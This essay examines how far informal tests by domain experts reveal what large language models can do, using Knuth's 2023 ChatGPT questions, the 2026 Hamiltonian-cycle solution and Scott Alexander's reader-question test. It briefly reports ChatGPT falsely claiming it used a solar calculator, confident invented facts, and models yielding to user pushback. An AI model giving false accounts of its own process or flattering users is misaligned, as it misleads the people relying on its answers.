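# Judging What Large Language Models Can Do by Informal Expert Use

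## The case for asking a model about your own field

In an informal expert test of a language model, someone gives the model questions or tasks from their own field and judges the answers themselves, with no fixed protocol. For example, a chemist might ask about a reaction she ran last year, or a tax lawyer might paste in a clause and ask what is wrong with it. People who disagree about artificial intelligence often urge each other to run this kind of test, usually by saying "go and try it on something you know". It takes an evening and little money, and for many people it is the only direct evidence they will ever have about what these systems can do. How much it establishes depends a good deal on which system gave the answers and what the tester concludes from them.

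### What sits behind the chat window

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to produce helpful replies. A chat model is one that people use by typing messages to it. It builds each reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from candidates with different probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Darius Teter, who hosts a podcast for Stanford Seed (2024), compared the process to reaching into a jar of marbles, where a vague question brings up a handful of the most common colours and more context guides the hand to a rarer one.

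One product can include several models, so its name does not identify which one was used. Companies offer several because the stronger models cost more to run and take longer, and most questions do not need them. In July, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which had a flagship called Sol, a fast model called Luna, and Terra in between. Paying users could also set the reasoning effort, which is how much work the model does before it replies. More effort takes longer and uses up the user's allowance sooner.

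By December 2026, ChatGPT's menu had more models, and a person's plan determined which ones they could use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, even if they choose the "Think" option for harder questions. Plus subscribers can use the newer GPT-6 Sol at medium or high effort. GPT-6 Pro, which runs on a stronger model called Astra, is available in the chat window only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 at medium effort once the week's GPT-6 Pro allowance runs out. A tester who doesn't watch the menu could start a list of questions on one model and finish it on another.

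A model's performance also depends on its tools. In a February 2026 guide in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick distinguished the model from its "harness", the software that lets it search, run code and take many steps in a row. A model that works this way, rather than only replying in a chat, is an agent. Mollick argued that the same model can behave very differently in a chat window and in a coding harness where it writes and tests software for hours.

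Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the choice of prompt, settings, tools and number of attempts used to draw out what a model can do. Someone who reports only "I asked ChatGPT and it got it wrong" leaves out nearly all of this information.

### Trying a model and measuring one

Judging a model by using it directly, with one's own prompts and criteria, is commonly called vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users vibe-test, describes people trying tasks from their own workflow and judging the replies by personal standards. An informal expert test is a vibe-test by someone who knows the field well enough to grade the answers.

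Systematic evaluation means testing with tasks, settings and scoring fixed in advance, on enough tasks to estimate a rate. It usually relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Mollick listed several problems with benchmarks in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, from November 2025. Many have public answer keys, which can end up in a model's training data, and some contain wrong answers. One popular benchmark includes a question about the title of a 1979 live album by the band Cheap Trick, and Mollick had no idea what a correct answer would show. Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means the best models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Private tests can become too easy as well. Mollick used to ask every image and video model for an otter on a plane, and had to stop for this reason.

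GDPval, the OpenAI study that Mollick held up as the best example of testing on real work, shows how much expert time careful measurement takes. Experts with an average of 14 years in their industries wrote realistic projects that would each take a person four to seven hours. Several models and a second group of paid experts then did every project. A third group graded the results without knowing which model or person had produced them, and spent more than an hour on each question. The best models of 2025 beat the human experts in software development and personal financial advice, but lost clearly to pharmacists and industrial engineers. So a programmer and a pharmacist who tried the same model that autumn could have formed opposite opinions of it and both been right about their own work.

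### The argument

The case for the informal expert test has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People disagree about what models can do now, quite apart from what they may do later.
2. Many of these opinions rest on screenshots, on old or weak models, or on hearsay.
3. A specialist can spot errors in their own field that a layperson would miss.
4. Therefore specialists who question a current model in their own field will replace poor evidence with better, and their reports should correct the debate.

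Experts disagree about how capable the models are. Scientific American's discussion prompt *What kinds of problems do you think AI will eventually master?* says that people with subject expertise "seem to repeatedly find the models lacking", but many other specialists report the opposite.

Most of the support for the claim that opinions rest on poor evidence comes from Mollick. In a March 2024 remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his weblog (2024), Mollick said that fewer than 5% of the people in his audiences had spent ten hours with a leading model. In *An Opinionated Guide to Using AI Right Now* (2025), he wrote that the vast majority of AI use involves free tools, and in the One Useful Thing guide of February 2026 he added that the stupid answers people post often come from a free model or a default the user never changed. Astral Codex Ten's *AMA (Ask Machines Anything)*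 puts forward a similar theory of why sceptics stay sceptical. These are the impressions of well-placed observers, not counts. They do describe a plausible selection effect, in which the cases people see are not typical of the cases they draw conclusions about, because the funniest failures are shared most widely. However, people share screenshots of successes too, and a free model's mistake is real evidence about a model that many people use, misleading only when someone presents it as evidence about the best model.

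Daniel Miessler (2026), a security specialist who writes about AI, argued in *Avoid the AI Expertise Trap* that an AI sounds smarter the further a topic lies from the listener's expertise, because anyone skilled enough with language can sound smart about things the listener hardly knows. The model need not be any better at those topics. It writes equally fluently about everything, but listeners are less able to spot its mistakes in subjects they don't know. Miessler offers no measurements, but examples are easy to find. Mollick (2024) reports in *Getting started with AI* that when he asked ChatGPT about a paper he had co-written, it made up plausible and almost correct material. He noticed immediately, but a reader from another field would have had no reason to doubt it.

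Miessler recommends keeping a list of deep questions on which the tester knows "the arguments backwards and forwards", and putting them to each new model. Mollick puts more weight on time. In the Stanford Seed interview, he gave ten hours as a "loose rule of thumb" for getting a feel for these systems, because early bad answers drive people away. He also said that people have to do this work themselves, because no one knows what AI is good or bad for inside a particular job and the companies that build the models have never tested it there. By July 2026, in a newer guide on One Useful Thing, he was recommending only that readers pay $20, give an agent one real task and look hard at the result, which he wrote would teach them more than any guide.

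Mollick's own trial in that guide shows how much an expert can learn from such a test. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol, running as an agent, the full text of his forthcoming book, which professional editors and proofreaders had already been through. It worked for 30 minutes, tracked down 195 references and returned pages of notes. He found every note accurate and complained only that the model was too nitpicky. Having written the book, he was about as well placed as anyone to judge the notes, but he could check only the ones he received. He could not tell how many errors the model had missed without a second, independent search of the whole text.

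First-hand trials do change experts' minds, as the argument requires. In *Small-Scale Question Sunday for May 18, 2025*, a thread on the forum The Motte, a biomedical engineer asked other specialists how accurate recent models were in their fields. The engineer had tried ChatGPT's GPT-4o months earlier, found the answers "quite terrible", and largely ignored language models for anything but coding. Later, needing a layman's explanation for a project, the engineer tried Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and followed up with graduate-level questions. The answers were good enough to overturn the earlier view. This is weak evidence of how far apart the models were, because one person was comparing them from memory, probably on different questions. The engineer also reported that the replies had improved their own understanding of some aspects, and an expert who is learning from an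 answer is no longer judging that part of it from prior knowledge.

### Where people know least

One objection is that people gain most from a model in the fields they know least, where they cannot check its answers.

Tom Cunningham's draft *A Question-answering Model of LLM Capabilities* (2025) treats a chatbot as an easy way to get knowledge that is already public. Let U be the set of questions the user can answer and B the set the chatbot can answer. In the simplest version of the model, the user consults the chatbot about a question exactly when it is in B and not in U.

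Suppose a pharmacist has ten questions about drug interactions, all of which she can answer, and ten about tax, none of which she can. If a chatbot can answer six of the drug questions and nine of the tax questions, then by Cunningham's rule she should consult it on those nine tax questions. But if she tests it in her own field, she finds it right six times in ten and decides it is mediocre. If the chatbot can instead answer nine drug questions and only three tax questions, it looks excellent on her test but can help her only three times. Her test measures the part of B that lies inside U, while the chatbot can help her only with questions in B that lie outside U.

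Cunningham's rule also assumes that the contents of both sets are public, so that a user who doesn't know the answer to a question still knows whether the chatbot can answer it. That is reasonable for predicting who will use chatbots and for what, but people are arguing about which questions chatbots can answer, and the rule assumes they already know. A real pharmacist has to guess how well the chatbot answers tax questions, and if her only evidence is how well it answers pharmacology questions, she is extrapolating from one field to another. GDPval's uneven results across occupations suggest that this is risky.

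The first of two decent replies uses the fuller version of the model, in which each question is a bundle of features, the true answer is a weighted sum of them, and both user and chatbot estimate the answer from questions they have seen before. Consulting the chatbot then helps when the part of a question outside the user's experience falls within the chatbot's. Many questions that come up at work mix the familiar and the unfamiliar. For example, a pharmacist who asks how to write off expired stock knows the stock but not the accounting. She can check the part of the answer about the stock, and a mistake there gives her some reason to distrust the rest.

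The other reply is that the gains do not lie mainly where people are ignorant. Mollick wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that AI is often most useful "where we're already expert enough to spot its mistakes", on tasks people could do themselves but should not spend time on. Cunningham's simplest version leaves this out, because it assumes that users who already know an answer can produce it without effort. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub, goes further, arguing that someone who understands a codebase can push a model much harder than a newcomer can, by telling it that a solution could be simpler or that the code already does something similar. If that is right, experts should test models on their own work, since that is where they will use them. It also means that part of a good result is due to the expert, and that a layperson who typed the same opening question and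 accepted the first reply would have got something worse.

### Existence claims and rate claims

Arguments over what models can do often mix two kinds of claim. An existence claim is a claim that a model can do something at least once under some conditions. A rate claim is a claim that a model succeeds at a kind of task a certain share of the time. Existence claims are about ability and rate claims are about reliability, and a model can have much of one without the other.

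One success can show that a model is able to do a task, provided that luck or a hint in the prompt is not a likely explanation, but one failure cannot show that it is unable to. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer and researcher, wrote when people were first trying OpenAI's GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the vast majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed", Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine". An expert who reports that a model cannot do something has therefore shown only that it did not do it with the prompts and settings the expert used.

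Trying prompts until one works can prove that a model has an ability while hiding that it is unreliable. An expert who gets the right answer on the eighth prompt can recognise it and stop, but someone who needed the answer could not tell the eighth reply from the other seven.

An evening of questions is too small a sample to estimate a model's error rate precisely. A model that is right 90% of the time would answer five out of five questions correctly in 59% of trials, and one that is right 70% of the time would do so in 17%. At 95% confidence, five straight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Twenty straight successes lower that limit to about 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes roughly 300. This uncertainty hardly matters for brainstorming, but it is critical for checking drug doses.

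In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Mollick asked several models to rate a dubious plan for delivering guacamole by drone, ten times each. Each model rated the plan fairly consistently, but ratings differed widely between models, which is worth knowing before taking business advice from any of them. Ten runs on one plan measure how consistent a model is on that plan, but not how well it judges business plans in general.

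The estimate is also less reliable than the arithmetic suggests, because the arithmetic assumes that the questions are a random sample from the field. Experts instead ask about the problem that took them a month, a famous trap for students, or whatever they were working on that morning. A list of the hardest questions makes the success rate look too low for everyday work, while a list of textbook classics makes it look too high, because their answers appear many times in the training data.

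## Donald Knuth's twenty questions in 2023 and his solved problem in 2026

Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, has been writing *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multi-volume reference work on algorithms, since 1962. He has published accounts of two encounters with language models. In April 2023 he tried twenty questions on ChatGPT, was impressed and amused, and decided to leave the subject to other people. In February 2026 a model solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Both accounts contain enough detail for other people to repeat or check the work, and several did.

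### Twenty questions in April 2023

Knuth (2023) thought of the questions while cycling home, during a correspondence with Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematics software Mathematica. He wrote all twenty before seeing any answers, and a graduate student put each of them to ChatGPT once. Most tested unrelated skills. Several asked for facts, others for odd pieces of writing, such as an essay without the word "the", and one was just "Why did you say that?" Knuth had no use for the information and wanted to see what form the answers took. He then posted every question and answer unedited, followed by his comments, which is better than picking out the best or worst reply afterwards.

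Only a few of Knuth's questions came from his own field. One asked why Mathematica gives the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1]. A binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing some number of things from a collection, and mathematicians have extended the definition to negative numbers. ChatGPT replied that Mathematica incorrectly returns 0. According to Knuth, Mathematica returns 1, and the correct value is 0, which specialists have accepted for more than fifty years. He called ChatGPT's answer "fouled up beautifully" and admired its English.

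Another question was where and when the sun would be directly overhead in Japan on July 4. Knuth's father had asked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, the same question before a trip there in 1968. ChatGPT answered Kagoshima, at noon. Knuth admitted that he didn't remember enough physics to check this, and a correspondent, Peter Weigel, told him it was wrong. The sun is never directly overhead north of the Tropic of Cancer, which is at about 23.5 degrees north, and Kagoshima is about eight degrees farther north.

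Knuth next asked, "Why did you say that?" ChatGPT answered that it had entered the date and location into a solar calculator. Knuth was testing whether it could work out what "you" and "that" referred to, so he passed it "with flying colors". But ChatGPT had no solar calculator, so the same reply would have failed a test of whether it could explain its own answers truthfully.

The answer about Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* was the most misleading. ChatGPT reported 51 chapters and an epilogue, in three titled parts of 18, 17 and 16 chapters. The novel actually has a prelude and 77 chapters, and its parts have different titles. Knuth thought the answer's tone was so confident that almost nobody who didn't know the book could have doubted it. He also made a slip, writing that the novel has four parts and then listing five. ChatGPT's invented figures add up, so a reader who judged the two accounts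 by consistency alone would have preferred the false one.

Some of his verdicts were more mixed. Asked for a sentence containing only five-letter words, ChatGPT wrote "Silly jokes told with mirth bring mirthful grins." Five of the eight words fit, which Knuth considered better than most people could do. Asked whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday, ChatGPT discussed economic indicators without mentioning that the market is closed at weekends, so Knuth marked the reply "Bad".

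Knuth found the responses "extremely impressive" overall and the prose better than 99% of what people write, but he was troubled by how convincingly the system made things up. He wrote that the topic was important but "emphatically not for me", and told Wolfram that he would leave such research to others and spend his own time on concepts that are "authentic and trustworthy". Twenty questions are plenty for that decision, though they would be a poor basis for a general claim about what AI can do, which Knuth didn't really make.

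OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, the month before, and the student had told Knuth that it did even better than "the system he could use". In May, Knuth asked Wolfram whether a function could convert hexadecimal numbers using one particular operator of the programming language Wolfram had invented. Wolfram suggested a different function. Later that day he gave the same question to GPT-4, which showed how to do it with the operator Knuth had asked about. Knuth called this "the best possible answer" and added the exchange to the end of the page on which he gives up the subject.

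### The same questions on later models

Other people soon tried the questions on GPT-4. By the end of May, the GitHub user Jessime (2023) had posted its answers to all twenty in *"Don Knuth Plays with ChatGPT" but with ChatGPT-4*. Several of Knuth's complaints did not apply to these answers.

| Question | ChatGPT, April 2023 | GPT-4, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica's value for Binomial[-1,-1] | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right, with a muddled explanation) |
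| Sun overhead in Japan on July 4 | Kagoshima, at noon | Nowhere in Japan (right) |
| Chapters in *The Haj* | 51 | 8 (the novel has 77) |
| Sentence of five-letter words | 5 of 8 words fit | 6 of 7 words fit |
| Essay without "the" | Only the first paragraph complies | The whole essay complies |
| NASDAQ on Saturday | No mention that the market is closed | Markets do not usually open at weekends |

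GPT-4 also worked out that an "optimystic" would be an optimistic mystic, which ChatGPT had missed. It did no better than ChatGPT on the ballet in the musical *Flower Drum Song*, again treating a question about the dance music as one about the plot. Its answer about the sun was good but contained an error that most readers would miss. It said the sun is never overhead anywhere in Japan, but Japan's southernmost territory, the atoll of Okinotorishima, lies within the tropics, at about 20 degrees north.

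In August 2025 the questions came up again on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. One commenter had asked ChatGPT 5 Pro about the binomial coefficient. It replied that Mathematica's value isn't exactly wrong, because mathematicians can extend the definition to negative numbers in more than one way. Mathematica's choice preserves a symmetry of the coefficients, while the choice that gives 0 preserves the rule behind Pascal's triangle. This answer is better than Knuth's question invited, because the question assumed one convention. An expert who grades by his own convention could mark such an answer down.

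Another commenter gave GPT-5 all twenty questions at once and found some answers better, but the model still failed to write a sentence using only five-letter words. Someone else got one from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4: "Every quiet mouse crept under thick brown boxes." A third explained that the task is hard for these systems because they process text in chunks of several characters rather than individual letters.

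By then the questions and Knuth's corrections had been online for more than two years, and commenters in the thread pointed out that later models may have trained on them. A model that now gives the right number of chapters in *The Haj* may be more accurate about novels in general, or it may have learned the answer from Knuth's page.

In a clearer case of the same kind, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam and bet that no AI would get an A on one of his exams before 2029. About three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, as Aaronson reported in *On overexcitable children* in March 2023. GPT-4's training data ended before the exam became public, so it could not have memorised the answers. Caplan, who had been right in dozens of earlier bets and predictions, admitted that he was wrong about this one.

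Newer models are not better at everything, though. *testing llms on undergraduate music theory* describes a 12-question test that had become too easy for recent models, so its author tried it on older ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0%, against 91% for Sonnet 5, and GPT-4.1 scored 16%, against 83% for GPT-5.5. Part of the gap arises because the older models reply immediately, while the newer ones reason first. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the author had no explanation. That result could be due to chance, since the test has only 12 questions.

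Knuth's experiment is still good evidence about the system that the student used. It shows that a model could write excellent prose, follow a conversation and invent a detailed table of contents, all in one sitting. That remains true however later models perform. The bad answers apply only to that system, since GPT-4 was already out. They don't give a useful success rate even for the old model, because a tester who tries each of twenty different tasks once learns a little about many abilities but can't measure how reliable any of them is.

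### Three routes through 27 points

Knuth returned to the subject because of a problem from a part of *The Art of Computer Programming* that he was still drafting. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a network of points joined by one-way arrows. Each point has a three-digit label, and each digit runs from 0 to m−1. When m = 3, there are 27 points, from 000 to 222. Three arrows leave every point, and each raises a different digit by 1, with m−1 wrapping around to 0. For example, the arrows from 021 lead to 121, 001 and 022.

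A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the arrows that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. The network for m = 3 has 81 arrows, and a Hamiltonian cycle uses 27 of them. Three such cycles could therefore use every arrow exactly once, if they fit together. One cycle in a solution for m = 3 begins like this:

022 → 002 → 000 → 001 → 011 → 012 → 010 → 020 → 021 → 121

After nine points, the route has visited every label that starts with 0, and it moves on to those that start with 1. The main difficulty is that the arrows it leaves unused must form two more complete routes, and they can easily form short loops instead.

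Knuth wanted a general rule that would produce three cycles for every m above 2. Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider had proved in 1982 that it can't be done for m = 2. Knuth had solved m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. Solutions therefore very likely existed for all larger m too, but nobody had a rule for constructing them.

### Thirty-one explorations

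Stappers gave the problem, in Knuth's exact wording, to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. The model worked as an agent that could write and run its own programs. Stappers told it to update a file of notes immediately after running each program. Knuth used those notes to reconstruct the session, which went through 31 numbered explorations.

Claude first restated the problem as deciding, at each point, which of the three cycles would take which of the three arrows. There are six ways to do that. It tried some simple formulas for the choice, but none worked. Then it tried searching all the possibilities for m = 3, but six options at each of 27 points give about 10^21 combinations, and the search was too slow.

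The useful idea came in exploration 15, when Claude sorted the points into layers by the sum of their digits, ignoring multiples of m. Every arrow raises one digit by 1, so it leads from one layer to the next, which gave the problem a more orderly structure. Claude then found individual solutions with simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes and accepts them more selectively over time. But these solutions followed no obvious pattern. After exploration 25, Claude wrote that such a search could find solutions but "cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

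In exploration 27, Claude came close. It found three routes that were each Hamiltonian for every m from 3 to 9, but they used some of the same arrows at a few points, 24 out of 729 when m = 9. Claude couldn't resolve the conflicts, and in exploration 29 it showed that many similar approaches could not work. In exploration 30 it went back to a solution from exploration 20 and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one of the digits. About an hour into the session, it turned this into a short Python program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

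The notes make the work look smoother than it was. Stappers told Knuth that he had restarted the session several times after random errors, losing some earlier results, and had to remind Claude repeatedly to update its notes.

### From a program to a proof

Stappers ran the program for all 50 odd values of m from 3 to 101 and got a perfect solution each time. The largest case involves more than a million points. Any competent programmer could repeat these checks without trusting Claude, Stappers or Knuth.

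Checks like these can still mislead. Knuth counted 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3 and tried extending each to larger odd numbers by a fixed recipe. Only 1,012 still worked at m = 5, and 16 of those failed at m = 7. The first cycle on his list produced a loop of 75 points at m = 5 instead of all 125.

Knuth wrote a proof that Claude's construction works for every odd m. For the first of the three cycles, he showed that the route covers all the points with the same first digit before that digit changes. While the first digit is 0, the third digit goes up by 2 each time the route passes through the layer whose digit sum is a multiple of m. When m is odd, steps of 2 around a circle of m values eventually reach all of them, so the route misses no points. The argument fails for even m because the steps reach only half the values. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works with the proof-checking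 language Lean, had posted a computer-checked version of Knuth's proof online by March 4.

Knuth also found that 760 solutions of the same general type work for every odd m. He wrote that Claude had discovered one of them "by deducing where to look". Claude found the construction, Stappers kept the session going and tested the result, and Knuth proved it correct and explained how it fitted into a larger family.

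### The even numbers

Claude did much worse when m was even. It had found separate solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 during the first session, but did not find a way to generalise them. When Stappers asked it to carry on after the odd case, it got stuck, and eventually it could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. He gave it another four hours on March 2. It made some progress, but spent the last part of the session mostly speeding up its search for individual solutions rather than looking for the general rule it needed.

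Other models solved the even case within days. On March 4 Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had written a program for every even m from 8 upwards. Ho had tested it on all even values up to 200 and on some larger ones up to 2000, where the network has 8 billion points. The pattern was too messy to prove by hand, so Ho gave the program to the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro, which wrote a 14-page proof. Ho said he had not needed to edit the proof, and Knuth described it as "apparently flawless".

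Keston Aquino-Michaels, using GPT and Claude together, found a much simpler construction for even m. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper about a system that runs many agents on mathematical research, reports that this construction passed computer checks up to m = 2000 but at first had no general proof. It adds that a later note supplied AI-written proof drafts for this construction and a second simple one. By the autumn, researchers had extended the problem to higher dimensions. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026) reports work on that version with five named models and lists which worked on the odd case and which on the even.

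Knuth had written that the problem "remains open for even values of m", but by March 6 he had added to the same document that it was settled. Anyone who had concluded from Stappers's sessions that AI could not solve the even case would have been out of date in less than a week. Those sessions also don't show that Opus 4.6 was incapable of solving it, since someone else might have got further with a different prompt.

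### One success and no success rate

*Claude's Cycles* supports its existence claim about as well as an informal test can. Luck doesn't undermine it, because a lucky guess with a proof for every odd m is still a solution. Memory is an unlikely explanation, since Knuth had been looking for the answer for weeks and the one relevant earlier paper he had missed didn't contain it. The prompt didn't give the answer away either, as the instructions Knuth quotes are about keeping notes. But the claim needs to specify that Claude Opus 4.6 solved the problem while it could run programs, with an experienced person restarting it and keeping it organised.

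Knuth's two accounts are a poor measure of how much models improved between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 a student typed each question once into a chat window, whereas in 2026 an agent worked for an hour on a single problem, testing its ideas as it went. The later model was stronger, but it also had tools and many more attempts. The problem also suited this way of working, because a program can quickly check a proposed solution for a given m. Historians and lawyers usually have no such check, so success on Knuth's problem is weaker evidence of what models can do in their fields.

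The account also isn't evidence of how often Claude solves problems of this kind. Knuth heard about the session because it had worked. If Claude had got stuck on odd m as well, Stappers might have mentioned it only briefly or not at all, and Knuth would have had no reason to write the paper. Other people were presumably giving their own open problems to the same model that month, and most of those who got nothing useful will have moved on without reporting it. This selection effect works in the opposite direction from the one that makes silly mistakes go viral, because in research, successes are much more likely than failures to be written up. Even the two failed sessions on even m are on record only because they followed a success.

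Knuth later had many more successes, with the same limitation. On his news page, *Recent News* (2026), he lists three improvements that GPT-5.4, coached by Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, made to a note he wrote in 2020. He also reports that a reader used Claude to find a serious bug in a program he had put online about 25 years earlier. By December he was giving a public lecture on the subject. The abstract, in Stanford University's *Donald Knuth's Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), describes the new tools as "unreliable a year ago" and now "amazingly helpful".

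Language models had also become a burden to Knuth, who has long paid readers $2.56 for each mistake they find in his books. According to Faisal (2026), in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, he told the audience that he was receiving as many as 300 error reports on some days and had suspended the payments. Many of the reports were evidently right, because he was spending much of his time on corrections. But Faisal does not say how many were false alarms, and nobody knows how many errors the models overlooked.

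A success rate requires a count that includes the failures. Command Line Systems' *Emacs In the Age Of Magic* (2026), an essay that draws on Scott Aaronson's account, gives one. An OpenAI model spent three hours on 8,000 research problems and produced 372 likely solutions, some of which would have made a human researcher's career. The rate of just under 5% applies only to that model, amount of effort and list of problems. Someone who had read only about the 372 would not have known about the more than 7,600 problems for which the model produced no likely solution.

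## Readers' questions put to a paid model

Knuth heard about Claude's session because it had worked. In the same month, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander ran an informal test in which failures were as visible as successes. He invited readers of his blog to send in questions, put them to Claude Opus 4.6, a paid model, and posted the answers in the comments, where the askers could say what they thought. Timestamps in readers' links to their own ChatGPT conversations date the test to about 13 February 2026. That date fits the model he used, which TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) had covered on 5 February.

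### Alexander's theory and rules

In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander theorises that sceptics think AI is too weak to be worth paying for, so they never find out what the paid models can do. They judge AI by Google's search summaries and screenshots of the week's most embarrassing mistake. If he is right, sceptics who see a paid model answer their own questions should be surprised by how good the answers are.

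He asked for questions that people wanted answered, rather than tricks. The ideal question would take about an hour of Google searches, plus some work to combine sources and do sums in a spreadsheet. He aimed to relay questions from at least twenty people but didn't promise to get to everyone's, and other subscribers could help with the rest. He would post the first answer he got, so he couldn't ask repeatedly and show only the best attempt. If he followed up on a mediocre answer, he would do so in the same chat so everyone could see the whole exchange.

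He also added a standing instruction to his settings, telling Claude to think hard and search the web if there was any chance it might make something up. He considered this fair because any user could do the same. It is fair for testing what the model can do, though someone who leaves the settings alone may get worse answers. One reader wondered whether the instruction made the answers more expensive. Someone relaying questions on a $100-a-month plan estimated, from how much of the weekly allowance they had used, that each question cost them at most ten cents, though the cost to Anthropic may differ.

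### Fourteen exchanges

The comment thread on Astral Codex Ten is very long, and many people never came back to judge the answers they got. The table lists 14 exchanges in which the asker knew something about the subject or had already worked on the question, and later judged Claude's answer. The exchanges cover a range of fields and outcomes, so the proportions are not a success rate.

| Question | Asker's background, by their own account | Did the answer hold up, in the asker's view? | Was the asker surprised by its quality? |
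|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Proto-Semitic come from? | Interested layperson | Partly; it overclaimed and neglected archaeology | No |
| Does an elongated orbit suggest that a giant planet is really a pair? | Works in exoplanet science | Not at first; yes after others clarified the question | Did not say |
| Can a root system be split into bases? | Already had a proof | Not at first; yes on the fourth answer | Yes |
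| Which tanks and injector suit a small rocket? | Had worked on a similar design | Yes, with some omissions | Yes |
| Which of two theories of human cognition has more support? | Writing a master's thesis on it | Yes; it found an article the asker didn't know | Yes |
| Which cases define an employer's liability in Minnesota? | Law student | Partly; "maybe a C" | Partly |
| Can the government pay certain part-time doctors for being on call? | Handles such queries at an agency | No; it missed the relevant handbook | Did not say |
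| What structure do stable matchings have in a generalised model? | Knew results that specialists rarely write down | No; mostly inaccurate or misleading | Did not say |
| Does one conjecture about differential equations imply an earlier theorem? | Mathematics PhD student | Partly; it explained why the obvious argument fails | No |
| What grease was on British rifle cartridges in India in 1857? | Had spent a couple of hours researching it | No, but it found useful sources | Partly |
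| How can a program adjust a path for a disc-shaped object? | Programmer with a working solution | Much better than other models' attempts | Yes |
| Why do medieval Italian churches have stripes? | Had written about them | Partly; it missed Moorish architecture | Did not say |
| How should an office process freedom of information requests? | Does this job for the US government | Partly; about an intern's first draft | No |
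| How does the US military split retirement contributions between taxed and untaxed pay? | Has clients with this problem | After a follow-up, it matched the asker's own guess | Did not say |

Some of these verdicts are better founded than others. The rocket designer could compare Claude's recommendation with their own team's decision, and the two matched almost exactly, including the pressures. The person with the retirement question had only a guess to check the answer against. Claude reported that it could find no authoritative rule and pieced together a likely explanation from a blog. The explanation matched the guess, and the asker called it a good answer, though neither the asker nor Claude knew whether it was true.

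### The origin of Proto-Semitic

Proto-Semitic is the lost ancestor of Arabic, Hebrew and Akkadian. One reader, who was somewhat sceptical of AI, asked for the most plausible theories of its origin and spread, based on recent evidence from linguistics, archaeology and genetics. Claude placed the language in or near the Levant in the late fourth millennium BC and called this a "converging picture from multiple disciplines".

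The asker called that "a ridiculous overclaim". The claim rested on a linguistics study that used a disputed statistical method for building family trees of languages, and a genetics study that was tentative and hard to interpret. Claude had barely discussed the archaeological evidence.

The two studies don't fit together well either. The first dates the language's origin to about 5,750 years ago. The second finds that ancestry from Iran entered the population at some point between 5,900 and 3,300 years ago. All but the first 150 years of that range come after the supposed origin, and, as the asker pointed out, Iran is not in the Levant. But the asker conceded that the answer was not "verifiably wrong", and that the genetic study was at least as much to blame as Claude.

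A defender replied that Claude had also written that there was no consensus about the homeland. It had, but the answer was still flawed. The overconfident sentence came closest to a short reply, so a hurried reader would remember it.

Someone then showed the criticisms to Claude, which agreed with nearly all of them. This is weak evidence that the criticisms were right, because chat models often give in to users who push back. Claude also guessed that the critic had in mind a disputed study of the Indo-European languages. The critic confirmed this and was impressed by the guess, though not by the original answer.

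### A planet that might be two planets

The exoplanet researcher's question came from a colleague who had tentatively detected two giant planets circling each other as they orbited a sunlike star. The researcher wanted to know whether a giant planet with a very elongated orbit is more likely to really be a pair.

Claude first answered a different question, about whether the star was one of a pair. The researcher said that the answer was correct but that the question had been clear. After a clarification, Claude discussed pairs of Jupiter-sized objects that drift through space without a star, and explained that the pair's orbit, if elongated, could show how the pair had formed. The researcher called this "a much better answer".

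Another reader noticed that Claude's answer still missed the point. The question was about the orbit around the star, but the answer used the planets' orbit around each other. That orbit can exist only if there are two planets, so its shape can't be a clue to whether there is a second one. A third reader added that astronomers dispute whether the drifting pairs exist, and that Claude's answer assumed they do.

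Someone put the question to Claude again with the thread's clarifications included. This time the researcher said that Claude did "a very good job" and gave roughly the answer the researcher had given their colleague. That is good evidence that Claude could work through the problem once it was clearly stated. But stating it clearly took several people, and the researcher, a specialist, had praised an earlier answer whose basic flaw someone else had to point out.

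### Splitting up a root system

The model succeeded on the mathematician's question, but only with its fourth answer. The question was about root systems, which are finite, highly symmetrical sets of arrows starting from a single point. One of the simplest has six arrows in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular hexagon. Any two arrows that don't lie along the same line form a basis for the plane, because combinations of them can reach every point. The mathematician asked whether the arrows in a root system can always be divided into bases. This is easy for the hexagon, where pairing neighbouring arrows gives three bases with no arrows left over.

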